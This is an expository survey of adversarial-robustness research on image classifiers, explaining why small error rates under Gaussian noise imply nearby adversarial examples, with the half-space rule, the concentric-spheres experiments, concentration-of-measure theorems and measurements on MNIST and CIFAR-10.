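# Errors under random noise, nearby adversarial examples, and correctors that query noisy inputs

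## Background: error rates, nearest errors and noise in high dimensions

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Machine-learning classifiers learn from labelled examples, and they make mistakes. To measure these mistakes, researchers either add random noise to an input many times and count how often the label is wrong, or look for the smallest change of any kind that makes it wrong. On images, the two measurements seem to conflict. A model can correctly label 99% of the noisy copies of an image and still mislabel an altered copy that is less than a twentieth as far from the original as the noisy ones are.

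Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported this gap and named the mislabelled near-copies "adversarial examples". One of their networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images with 784 pixels, each pixel a number between 0 and 1. When they added random noise of typical size 0.1 to every pixel of the training images, the network made no errors. At 0.3 per pixel, it got 5% wrong. When they instead searched for changes that caused errors, they found one for every training image, with an average size of only 0.058 per pixel.

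Much of this gap follows from the geometry of random noise in high dimensions, as a short calculation shows.

### Error sets, error rates and distances

An input is a list of n numbers, so it is a point in n-dimensional space. The distance between two inputs is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The error set E contains every input that the model gets wrong.

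The error rate μ is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution lies in E. The same E can have very different error rates under different distributions. For example, the digit network of Szegedy and colleagues had an error rate of 0% on its training images, 1.64% on fresh test images, and 5% on training images with noise of 0.3 per pixel. Most of what follows concerns the noise error rate of a single input x, which is the share of copies that lie in E when random noise is added to many copies of x.

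The nearest-error distance, d(x, E), is the distance from x to the closest point of E. An adversarial example is an error, usually found by searching, that is close to an input the model answers correctly. Definitions vary a little. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines it by the smallest change to x that alters the model's answer, whatever the true label. If the model is right about x and the change doesn't affect the true label, the changed input is the closest point of E.

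That last condition, that a noisy copy has the same correct label as the clean original, is an assumption, and *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) states it openly. A slightly grainy picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, but the assumption has to fail for large enough changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that shifting each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which has no correct label. Random noise must be larger to destroy an image. With noise of size 1 on every pixel, the digits of Szegedy and colleagues were hardly readable, but a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly.

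### Long noise, short steps

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ adds to each coordinate an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. We write z for the list of n draws. What follows relies almost entirely on two facts about z.

The length of z is almost always close to σ√n. Each squared coordinate averages σ², so the squared length averages nσ², and when there are many coordinates the high and low draws mostly cancel out. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) quotes the precise version: the average length falls short of σ√n by at most a constant times σ, and the chance that the length differs from that average by more than tσ is at most 2e^(−t²/2). The spread does not grow with n. For example, a 32 × 32 image from CIFAR-10, a common test set of photographs, has n = 3,072 colour values.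 With σ = 0.1, the noise length is about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54, and fewer than one noise vector in a thousand has a length more than 0.4 away from the average. Almost all noisy copies of x therefore lie in a thin shell around x.

Along any one fixed direction, though, the noise moves x by only about σ. Let w be a vector of length 1. The movement along w is w·z = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, which is again normal, with variance σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²) = σ². So a noise vector of length 5.54 typically moves the image by about 0.1 along any direction chosen beforehand. The rest of its length is in the 3,071 directions at right angles to that one.

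### The half-space rule

The function Φ turns distances along one direction into probabilities. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is below t, and the inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to t. A draw is below −2.33 with probability 1%, below −3.09 with probability 0.1%, and below −4.75 with probability one in a million.

Now suppose that E is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For a linear classifier with two labels this is exactly true. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and compares it with a threshold, and once the true label is fixed, its errors are all the points on the far side. Let x lie outside E at distance d from the boundary, and let w be the direction of length 1 that points from x straight at the boundary. Noise carries x into E when it moves x at least d along w, and how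 far it moves in the other directions makes no difference. Since w·z is normal with standard deviation σ,

μ = P(w·z ≥ d) = Φ(−d/σ),

and solving for d gives the half-space rule:

d(x, E) = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign is there because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever μ is below one half. The dimension n has dropped out.

Ford and colleagues apply the rule to n = 3,072, σ = 0.1 and a noise error rate of 1%. The nearest error is at 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23, while a typical noisy copy is at 5.54, about 24 times as far away. If the direction w is spread evenly over the coordinates, a change of length 0.23 shifts each colour value by about 0.004, roughly one step on the 256-step scale of ordinary image files. The noise shifts a typical value by about 25 steps. This noise is easy to see but causes an error only 1% of the time, whereas the change that reaches the nearest error is too small to see.

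With n = 3 and everything else the same, the nearest error is still at 0.23. A typical noise vector is about 0.1 × √3 ≈ 0.17 long, which is shorter than the distance to the boundary, so the 1% error rate comes from occasional draws that are longer than typical. Going from 3 dimensions to 3,072 moves the noisy copies farther from the original point without changing the distance to the nearest error.

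Lowering the error rate helps remarkably little, as the rule shows for n = 3,072 and σ = 0.1:

| Noise error rate μ | −Φ⁻¹(μ) | Nearest-error distance | Noise length ÷ that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.31 | 18 |
| one in a million | 4.75 | 0.48 | 12 |

Cutting the error rate under noise ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance to the nearest error. A linear model would need an error rate below 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ for its nearest error to be as far away as the noisy copies are, and no amount of random testing could establish such a rate.

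Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already proved a version of this for linear classifiers. They showed that random noise that flips the answer a fixed small share of the time must be longer than the shortest change that flips it, by a factor that grows like √n. For a 1% share and 3,072 coordinates, their bounds put the factor between 17 and 38, a range that includes the 24 above.

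Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the role of dimension with a toy example. Each image is a square containing one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They add a tiny constant to every pixel of the vertical images and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels labels every image correctly, but it uses only the faint difference in brightness, not the line's direction. They shrink the constant as the images grow, so that the answer always flips at distance 0.1. At 2,500 pixels, the classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times that long. So a classifier can have an error rate of zero on clean images even when there are errors very close to all of them.

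They also measured the gap on real digits, using a linear classifier trained to tell 4s from 5s, with each image scaled to length 1. Changes found by search flipped the answer at an average length of 0.08, while random noise had to reach length 0.97 to flip 1% of answers. The ratio is about 12, which matches the half-space rule for 784 pixels (√784 ÷ 2.33 ≈ 12). The random noise was longer than the average distance from one of these images to the nearest image of the other digit, which was 0.72, but it rarely changed the answer because little of it lay in the direction that does so.

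The derivation only covers error sets that are half-spaces, but neural networks are not linear, so their error sets may have other shapes. If E consisted of all points more than 5.71 away from x, the noise error rate would again be about 1%, but no error would be closer than 5.71. If E were a tiny region at distance 0.01 from x, random noise would almost never land in it. Using the half-space as a first model therefore needs some justification.

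Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly. Daniely and Mehalel have since proved a result along these lines for convolutional networks with random, untrained weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth internal functions. They show that the slope of the output hardly changes over the short distance needed to flip its sign. A single step along the slope therefore flips the answer with probability at least 95%, and for a typical input x the step has a length of order ‖x‖/√n, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Training could change this behavior. The experiments on photographs under Gaussian noise will test whether trained networks obey the half-space rule. Isoperimetric inequalities will then give bounds that hold for error sets of any shape.

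### Searching for the nearest error

A formula gives the distance to the nearest error for a half-space, but computing that distance exactly for a trained network is NP-hard, so no known exact method stays practical as networks grow. Researchers instead search for nearby errors, and most of them use the gradient.

The search needs a loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent, the search that Mądry and colleagues made standard, first fixes a permitted region around x, say all images within some distance ε. It starts at a random point of the region and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step has left the region, it moves back to the closest permitted point. Then it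 repeats. In symbols,

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sgn ∇L(x_t, y)),

where L is the loss, y the correct label, α the step size and Π the move back into the region. The sign function sgn shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down, which suits a limit on the change per pixel. With a limit on Euclidean distance, the step usually follows the gradient itself.

This procedure looks for the worst point within a given distance. Other searches, which *AttackBench* (2024) calls minimum-norm attacks, look for the smallest change that causes a wrong answer.

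Either way, the search may overestimate the distance to the nearest error but can't underestimate it, because any error it finds is in E and the nearest one is at most that far away. If the search finds no error, there may still be one nearby, since the search may have stopped at a local maximum.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how much a good gradient search can overestimate the distance to the nearest error. They used a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units, small enough for a verification program to prove the true minimum distance, defined by the largest change to any one pixel. In the 38 of 90 cases where the program finished on the ordinary network, the search came within about 12% of the true minimum on average. In many individual cases across their tests, however, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller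 than the distance the search found, because the search had settled in a local minimum.

Restarting the search from other random points helps less than it might seem to, and agreement among restarts is weak evidence that the search has found the nearest error. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as good evidence that gradient methods will not find points with much higher loss, but granted that isolated points of this kind could exist. Carlini and colleagues could check whether a search had found the nearest error on their small network, and taking random steps before the search did not help much.

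Researchers currently run many searches and keep the smallest distance found for each input, which is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build such collections of searches under a fixed budget of model queries. With a budget of 4,000 queries, their collection for Euclidean distance did at least as well as AutoAttack, the usual fixed set of four searches, on 12 of 13 models.

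This bias is easy to allow for because the measured distance to the nearest error can be too large but never too small. A measured distance of 0.2 means that there is an error within 0.2. Without a proof, a report that a model has no errors within 0.2 is only as reliable as the search behind it.

### Correctors

A corrector is an algorithm that computes an answer for an input x by querying a faulty model, the base model, at random points related to x and combining the results. The idea comes from the theory of computation. According to *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024), Blum and co-authors showed in 1993 that, for certain functions, a corrector can turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability.

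The method depends on most random points being classified correctly, and in the worked example 99 in 100 noisy copies get the correct label. But the nearest error is only 0.23 from the image, far inside the shell where the noisy copies lie. An attacker can often use a gradient search to find an error about that close and give it to the corrector as input. Can random queries repair errors this close to the image?

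## Two concentric spheres: a small error rate forces nearby errors

The half-space rule holds only when the error set fills everything beyond a flat boundary. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found a task on which the shape of the error set does not matter. They proved that for any model with a given small error rate on this task, the average distance from an input to the nearest error is within a certain bound, which is small in high dimensions.

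### Telling two spheres apart

Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. It lies with equal probability on one of two spheres centered at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. Every position on a sphere is equally likely. The classifier has to decide which sphere the point came from.

A person could solve this task by hand, by computing the length of the input and comparing it with 1.15. That rule makes no errors, and no change shorter than 0.15 can cause one, so the task itself doesn't make nearby errors unavoidable. The task is attractive because everything about the data is known. Researchers can draw as many new test points as they like, and they know the correct label of every point on either sphere.

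Gilmer and colleagues first trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden ReLU units, which pass on positive sums and output zero for negative ones. They trained it on 50 million distinct points, and it made no errors when tested on 10 million new points from each sphere.

Next they searched for errors with a version of projected gradient descent that rescaled the point to its original length after every step, which kept it on its sphere. The correct label therefore could not change during the search, and any error it found was a point that the data distribution could have produced. With photographs, people can always object that the altered image is unlike anything a camera would record. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

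That is very close for this space. Two random points on the inner sphere are nearly at right angles as seen from the centre, so they are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Among 10,000 random points, the closest pair was 1.25 apart. A typical point was only about a seventh of that distance from an error, even though 20 million random draws had turned up no errors.

The effect depends on the dimension. With 2 dimensions, the same kind of network made no errors on either circle after training on only 100 points. With 10 to 90 dimensions, the search eventually stopped finding errors in the trained networks, though this does not prove that there were none. With 100 dimensions, the average distance settled at about 0.7, and with 500, at 0.18.

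Two-dimensional slices through the 500-dimensional space give some idea of how errors can be both close and rare. In a slice through two random directions, the network's boundary was almost the ideal circle midway between the spheres. In a slice through two errors found by the search, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. A random point almost never lies near a slice of this second kind.

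### Wrong coefficients, right answers

Perhaps the ordinary network was just badly suited to measuring lengths. To check, Gilmer and colleagues built a network that could hardly be better suited. It has a single hidden layer of 1,000 units, each of which squares a weighted sum of the coordinates. The output adds up the squares, multiplies the total by one learned number and adds another. After a rotation of the axes, which changes no distances, the output has the same sign as

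α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where z₁, …, z₅₀₀ are the coordinates of the input along the new axes. A positive value means "outer sphere". The boundary is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squeezed by a different amount along each axis.

This network classifies every point on both spheres correctly if and only if every coefficient α_i is between 1/1.69 ≈ 0.592 and 1. A coefficient outside that range causes an error where one of the spheres crosses axis i and the other coordinates are 0. On the inner sphere, z_i = 1 at that point and the formula gives α_i − 1, so the answer is wrong if α_i is greater than 1. On the outer sphere, z_i = 1.3 and the formula gives 1.69α_i − 1, so the answer is wrong if α_i is less than 1/1.69.

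Trained on 50 million fresh points, the quadratic network reached a perfect solution. Trained on a fixed set of one million points, it ended with 394 of its 500 coefficients outside the permitted range. Yet it too made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at 10⁻¹¹. (These figures come from a caption. The running text gives 325 wrong coefficients and a rate of 10⁻²⁰ for what appears to be the same network, but a later passage agrees with the caption, so its figures are the ones to go by.)

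Most of the coefficients can be wrong and the answers still right, because coefficients that are too high cancel out those that are too low. On the inner sphere, the squares z_i² add up to 1, so the formula gives a weighted average of the coefficients, minus 1. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so no single coefficient gets much weight and the weighted average stays close to the plain average.

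In an extreme case, 250 coefficients equal 1.1 and the other 250 equal 0.5, so all 500 are wrong. Let s be the share of a point's squared length that lies along the first 250 axes. On the inner sphere the formula gives 1.1s + 0.5(1 − s) − 1, which is positive (an error) only if s is above 5/6. For a random point, s is close to 1/2, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so an error is more than ten standard deviations away and has a probability below 10⁻³⁰. On the outer sphere an error occurs only if s is below 0.153, which is just as unlikely. But a typical point on the inner sphere is only 0.36 away from an error, because enlarging its coordinates on the first 250 axes and shrinking the others raises s from 1/2 to 5/6 within that distance.

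For general coefficients, Gilmer and colleagues estimate the error rate with a normal approximation. On the inner sphere, the rate is about Φ(m/v), where m is the sum of the 500 values (α_i − 1), which is negative for any accurate network, and v² is twice the sum of their squares. The approximation is crude this far into the tail. For the extreme case above, it gives about 10⁻¹⁸, which is too high by many orders of magnitude. The estimate of 10⁻¹¹ is therefore a rough guess at a rate too small to measure.

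Training does not push the network toward a perfect solution, and can even push it away from one. When Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network at a perfect solution and kept training it, the average loss fell, but the worst loss anywhere on the spheres rose quickly. After 1,000 steps, the search could find errors. The average loss falls when the network becomes more confident about typical points, and points near the axes are too rare to affect the average.

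They also showed that, in 2,000 dimensions, a model of this kind could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴.

### The bound for error sets of any shape

Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a model gets wrong, μ the share of the inner sphere that E covers, and d(E) the average distance from a random point of the inner sphere to the nearest point of E. The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues says that, for any model whatever, d(E) is at most of the order of

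Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

The proof has three steps.

First, caps are the worst case, because no other set of errors with the same error rate is farther away on average. A cap is the part of a sphere on one side of a flat cut, like the region north of a line of latitude. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, among all sets covering the same share of the sphere, a cap gains the least when one adds all points within a distance t of it. So for every t, a cap leaves the largest possible share of the sphere farther than t away. The average distance to a set is the sum (strictly, the integral) of these shares over all t, so a cap also has the largest possible average distance.

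Second, the edge of the cap is near the equator. Turn the sphere so that the cap is the set of points with x₁ > h, where x₁ is the first coordinate. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, and in high dimensions a single coordinate is nearly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Hence

μ = P(x₁ > h) ≈ 1 − Φ(h√n), which gives h ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

Third, a random point is near the equator too. The shortest path from a point at height x₁ to the cap goes straight toward the pole, and its length is about h − x₁ when both heights are small. Since x₁ averages 0, the average distance is about h.

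The proof sketch in the paper contains two mistakes, neither of which affects the result. It sets h√n equal to Φ⁻¹(μ), which is negative for a small error rate and would put the edge of the cap on the wrong side of the equator. The correct value is Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), as in the theorem. The sketch also wrongly multiplies the distance by √2. The curve that Gilmer and colleagues plot in the main text has neither mistake, and it closely matches the average distance to actual caps, which they computed from a million random points.

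For n = 500, √n is 22.4. If a model errs on 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. At an error rate of one in a million, the bound is 0.21. For the average distance to reach 0.5, the formula requires an error rate near 10⁻²⁹, and the exact value for the sphere is even smaller.

The formula matches the half-space rule with σ = 1/√n because a random point on the unit sphere is almost the same as the centre plus Gaussian noise with that σ. But the half-space rule gives the distance from x, the centre of the noise, whereas the theorem concerns the distance from a typical random point.

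Gaussian noise has an exact version of the same inequality. If the noise error rate is μ, the share of noisy copies within distance t of an error is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ), whatever the shape of the error set. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. The centre may be much farther away. In the earlier example, the errors are all the points more than 5.71 from x, but a typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from an error.

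The inequality also limits how far most errors can be from correctly classified points. If a model is right on 99% of the inner sphere, at least 95% of its errors lie within 0.045 of a point that it gets right. A corrector therefore doesn't have to search far from most errors to find a right answer, although a random query may still miss it. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on the spheres, errors found by search are not a special class. Most errors of any accurate model are close to points that it classifies correctly, whether an attacker found them or they turned up by chance, and the attacker's errors have no hidden feature that a detector could use to identify them.

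If the error rate is exactly zero, the theorem gives no limit at all, and the perfect quadratic network shows that zero is attainable.

### Sixty networks compared with the bound

The bound is an upper limit, so a network's errors could be much closer than it requires. To see how close they were, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks in 500 dimensions. They used three designs: the ReLU network with two hidden layers, the quadratic network, and a much larger ReLU network with eight layers and 29 million parameters. They trained each design on five amounts of data, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, with four random starts for each amount. Several times during training, they estimated the error rate from a million random points and the average distance to an error by searching from 100 points.

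All three designs, including both the large network and the simple quadratic one, stayed close to the theoretical curve throughout. A few networks appeared slightly better than the optimum, which is impossible and must be due to sampling noise or to searches that missed the nearest error. At a given error rate, the nearest errors of these networks were about as far away as any model's could be, so moving them farther away meant lowering the error rate.

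This agreement only covers error rates that can be measured with a million random points, because more accurate networks do not appear on the plot. It seems to break down later in training, judging by the first ReLU network. A cap at an average distance of 0.18 would cover about 3 in 100,000 points of the inner sphere, so 10 million test points should have included about 300 errors, but they included none. The fully trained network's errors were therefore closer than its error rate required, and the theorem explains only part of their closeness.

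### Theorems for other distributions

The proof uses only one property of the sphere, concentration of measure, which means that every set of moderate size is close to almost every point. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that this property is enough on its own to force nearby errors. Let a(b) be the largest share of inputs that can be farther than distance b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. They proved that if the error rate is greater than a(b), more than half of all inputs are within distance b of an error.

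Suppose instead that at least half of the inputs are farther than b from every error. By the definition of a(b), all but a share a(b) of the inputs are within b of this half. The errors make up more than a(b) of the inputs, so at least one error is within b of this half, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of the inputs are therefore within b of an error. By the same definition, all but a share a(b₂) of the inputs are within b₂ of these, and so within b + b₂ of an error.

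On the unit sphere, and for many other standard distributions scaled to a similar size, a(b) falls off like e^(−knb²) for some constant k, so the distances are of order 1/√n for any fixed error rate, as Gilmer and colleagues found. The theorem also covers lists of independent discrete symbols, where distance is the number of symbols changed.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, aimed closer to images. They treated an image as a point in a cube whose n coordinates are pixel values between 0 and 1, and let U be the highest density that a class of images reaches anywhere in the cube (a class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1). They considered any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from this class is either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of a point with another label, with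 probability at least

1 − U · e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this probability is above 99.9%, while the diagonal of the cube for MNIST-sized images has length 28. The formula doesn't include an error rate because any change of label counts here as a success for the attacker, even if the correct label also changes.

The guarantee depends heavily on U. If a class fills only a smaller cube with sides half as long, its density is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, and the formula gives no guarantee for ε below about 9.3. Real image classes are likely to be packed far more tightly.

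Shafahi and colleagues also show that a large number of pixels is not enough to cause vulnerability. Replacing each pixel of every MNIST digit with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels multiplies the dimension by four. It also doubles both the distances between images and the distance within which the best possible classifier can be fooled, so that classifier is no more vulnerable relative to the distances between images. In experiments, networks with ordinary training became easier to fool as the digits grew. For networks trained on adversarial examples, the distance needed to fool them roughly doubled each time the digits doubled in width. Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values and the same number of classes. The photograph classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without training on adversarial examples.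 Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which are less tightly packed.

### Measuring real images

Gilmer and colleagues made a first attempt to measure whether real images concentrate the way points on a sphere do, using MNIST. The sphere's bound holds for every possible error set, so a single set that violates it would show that MNIST is different. They looked for a half-space that contains 1% of the digits and is as far as possible from the rest. Unlike points on the sphere, the digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so they took the direction of greatest variation and placed the boundary with 1% of the training images beyond it.

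On the test images, this half-space had an error rate of 1% and an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network they trained had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3. So an error rate of about 1% does not force errors to be anywhere near as close as 1.3. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples had an error rate of 1.4%, and its errors were at an average distance of about 5.0 (this figure comes from a search, so the true distance may be smaller). Training on adversarial examples moved errors farther away on MNIST despite a slightly higher error rate, whereas on the spheres the only way to move errors away is to have fewer of them.

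The distance to a half-space depends strongly on its direction. Another half-space, with its boundary perpendicular to a direction in which the digits hardly vary, contained only 0.01% of the images, but its average distance from the images was 0.084.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) extended the idea from one half-space on one set of digits to a general method. They fix an error rate and a permitted change, then search a family of regions for the one that grows least when expanded to include every image within the permitted change of it. When the change is limited per pixel, each region is everything outside a set of boxes placed around dense clusters of images. Any region the search finds could in principle be the error set of some classifier, so the best possible classifier is at least as robust as that one, and may be more so.

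On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues allowed a change of at most 8/255 in each colour value. The network of Mądry and colleagues erred on 12.7% of clean test images, and attacks within this range succeeded on 53%. The search found a region containing 14.2% of the images, and expanding it to include every point within the same range raised this to only 29.2%. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the gap was much smaller. Attacks on the trained network succeeded on 10.7% of images, and the expanded region contained 8.3%. Mahloujifar and colleagues took this to mean that the MNIST network was already close to the limit of possible robustness.

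That conclusion did not last. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces instead and found regions that hardly grow at all. For MNIST at 0.3 per pixel, a region containing 1.25% of the images grew to 1.75%, where the earlier method had needed 7.2%. For CIFAR-10 the change was just as large:

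| Error set on CIFAR-10 | Share of images in it | Share within 8/255 of it |
|---|---|---|
| Network of Mądry and colleagues | 12.7% | 53.0% |
| Boxes, Mahloujifar and colleagues, similar error rate | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| Boxes, Mahloujifar and colleagues, lower error rate | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Half-space, Prescott and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.3% |

They also tried both methods on artificial Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, where theory gives the answer. If every coordinate may change by up to one standard deviation, a region containing half of the data must grow to cover at least 84.13% of it. The half-space search found a region that grew to 84.18%. Every region the earlier method found grew to cover all of the data.

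A half-space can grow this slowly if, for example, the error set is the brightest 5% of photographs. Changing every colour value by at most 8/255 changes a photograph's average brightness by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Photographs differ in brightness by much more than this, so such a change can move few of them into the error set. Prescott and colleagues proved the matching statement for Gaussian data whose spread differs by direction. For Euclidean distance, the best error set is a half-space across the direction of greatest spread, and the standard deviation in that direction replaces the 1/√n of the unit sphere. High dimension therefore doesn't force errors to be nearby if the data vary widely in some direction.

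They conclude that concentration of measure is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing image classifiers. This seems right as a statement about error rates, because a 5% error rate on photographs does not by itself force errors to be near most photographs.

### Error sets that a learner would produce

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the earlier measurements use only the positions of the images and ignore their labels, so reassigning all the labels at random would not change the answer. The measurements therefore allow for classifiers that no training method would produce, such as one that gets the brightest 5% of photographs wrong and everything else right.

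Two Gaussian clusters, one for each class, illustrate the problem. The error set that grows least is a half-space at the end of one cluster farthest from the boundary between the classes. The images there are the easiest to classify, and any sensible classifier gets them right. Real errors gather near the boundary, where both clusters have points.

To bring in the labels, Zhang and Evans score each image by how much people disagree with its official label. The score is 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. It is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if some other label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same different label. The shares come from a dataset of human judgements of the CIFAR-10 test images. Leading robust models tended to fail on images whose labels people dispute, with an average score between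 0.17 and 0.23 for the images they got wrong, compared with below 0.1 for all test images.

They then repeated the search for slow-growing regions, but accepted only regions with an average score of at least 0.17. For models that misclassify about 8% of clean images, and changes of up to 8/255, the estimated limit on robust accuracy (the share of images a model gets right under every permitted change) fell from 90% to about 82%. The best model at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%.

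The 82% figure comes from a search, so a better search might find a region that grows more slowly and raise the limit, as Prescott and colleagues raised the earlier one. The disagreement score is also only a rough proxy for what a learner can learn. But the direction of the change is informative. When the errors have to be where real models make them, more of the images have errors nearby, which closes part of the gap between theory and practice.

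### Small volumes and large models

In separate work, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if some classifier withstands every change of length ε on nearly all inputs, then at least one class must have nearly all of its probability in a region of tiny volume. They call such data "concentrated", but this property is different from concentration of measure and has the opposite effect on robustness.

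The inputs can be scaled to fit into a ball of radius 1. Within the region that the classifier assigns to one class, the safe points are those farther than ε from the region's edge. Removing a layer of thickness ε from a region inside the ball leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume, where n is the number of dimensions, and this fraction is below e^(−nε). With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, the safe points occupy less than a ten-trillionth of the region's volume, so robustness is possible only if most of the class lies among them.

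Pal and colleagues prove that small volume suffices if the regions are also far enough apart that widening each by 2ε includes little of the other classes. Without this separation, two classes could occupy the same small region. In their example on the unit sphere, one class surrounds a pole P, with the angle from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 radians, and the other is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class grows without limit toward P, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues no longer guarantees nearby errors. A flat cut at angle 0.1 separates the classes perfectly. Changes of up to 0.01 make it misclassify a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second, however high the dimension.

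The concentric spheres are also packed in this sense. Each is a shell with no volume, and the two are 0.3 apart, so comparing a point's length with 1.15 is a robust rule. But concentration of measure holds in full within each sphere, so any model that errs on a noticeable share of a sphere has errors near almost all of it. A robust classifier can therefore exist for data on which every classifier with a small but nonzero error rate is fragile. Pal and colleagues prove that such robust classifiers exist but give no general way of finding them.

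In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) relate a model's size to the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the model's answer changes, whether that answer is right or wrong. The model has p parameters and is trained on N examples with n coordinates each, where p is at least N. They prove that if the model fits its training labels better than any model of its kind could predict fresh ones, as happens when it memorises noisy labels, then with high probability the average distance is at most of order √(p/(Nn)), or of order 1/√n if that is larger. For a model with about as many parameters as examples, the bound is of order 1/√n. To keep the distance from shrinking as the dimension grows, p must be at least of order Nn, which for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 is about 150 million, up to an unknown constant factor. In their experiments on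 MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances.

Their proof assumes that the data satisfy an isoperimetric inequality like the one for the sphere. The measurements by Prescott and colleagues are evidence against this for photographs, at least if n is the number of colour values. Von Berg and colleagues suggest reading n as the smaller number of directions in which the data vary, which makes the assumption more plausible and the required model smaller. Gaussian noise around a single photograph satisfies the inequality exactly, whatever the distribution of photographs, so no assumption is needed in that case.

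## Photographs under Gaussian noise: test error and adversarial examples together

The distribution of photographs has no known formula, but adding Gaussian noise to a single photograph gives a distribution with simple geometry. Ford and colleagues therefore studied one test image at a time, measuring how much noise it took to cause occasional errors and how far away the nearest error was. When the boundary is flat, the half-space rule relates these two numbers exactly, and they checked whether it also relates them for trained networks.

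### Noise errors and nearest errors on the same images

Ford and colleagues tested five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 photographs: an ordinary network, one that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples, and one trained on noisy images. The other two classified photographs from ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, and one was also trained on noisy images. For noise training, Ford and colleagues picked a random noise level between 0 and 0.4 for each image, added Gaussian noise of that level and kept the original label.

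For each test image, the researchers found the σ at which the network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Under the half-space rule, the nearest error at that error rate should be 2.33σ away. They compared this distance with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find within a distance of 1.

Most of the results were close to the line that the rule predicts, though each plotted point is the median of 50 images, so single images may deviate more. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are no closer than expected, given how often these networks err in noise. A flat boundary with the same error rate in noise would put errors at similar distances, so the distances can be explained without strange folds in the boundary or tiny pockets of error around every image.

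The adversarially trained network deviated most from the rule. Its nearest errors were farther away than predicted, though some of the difference could come from the search, which can only overestimate the distance.

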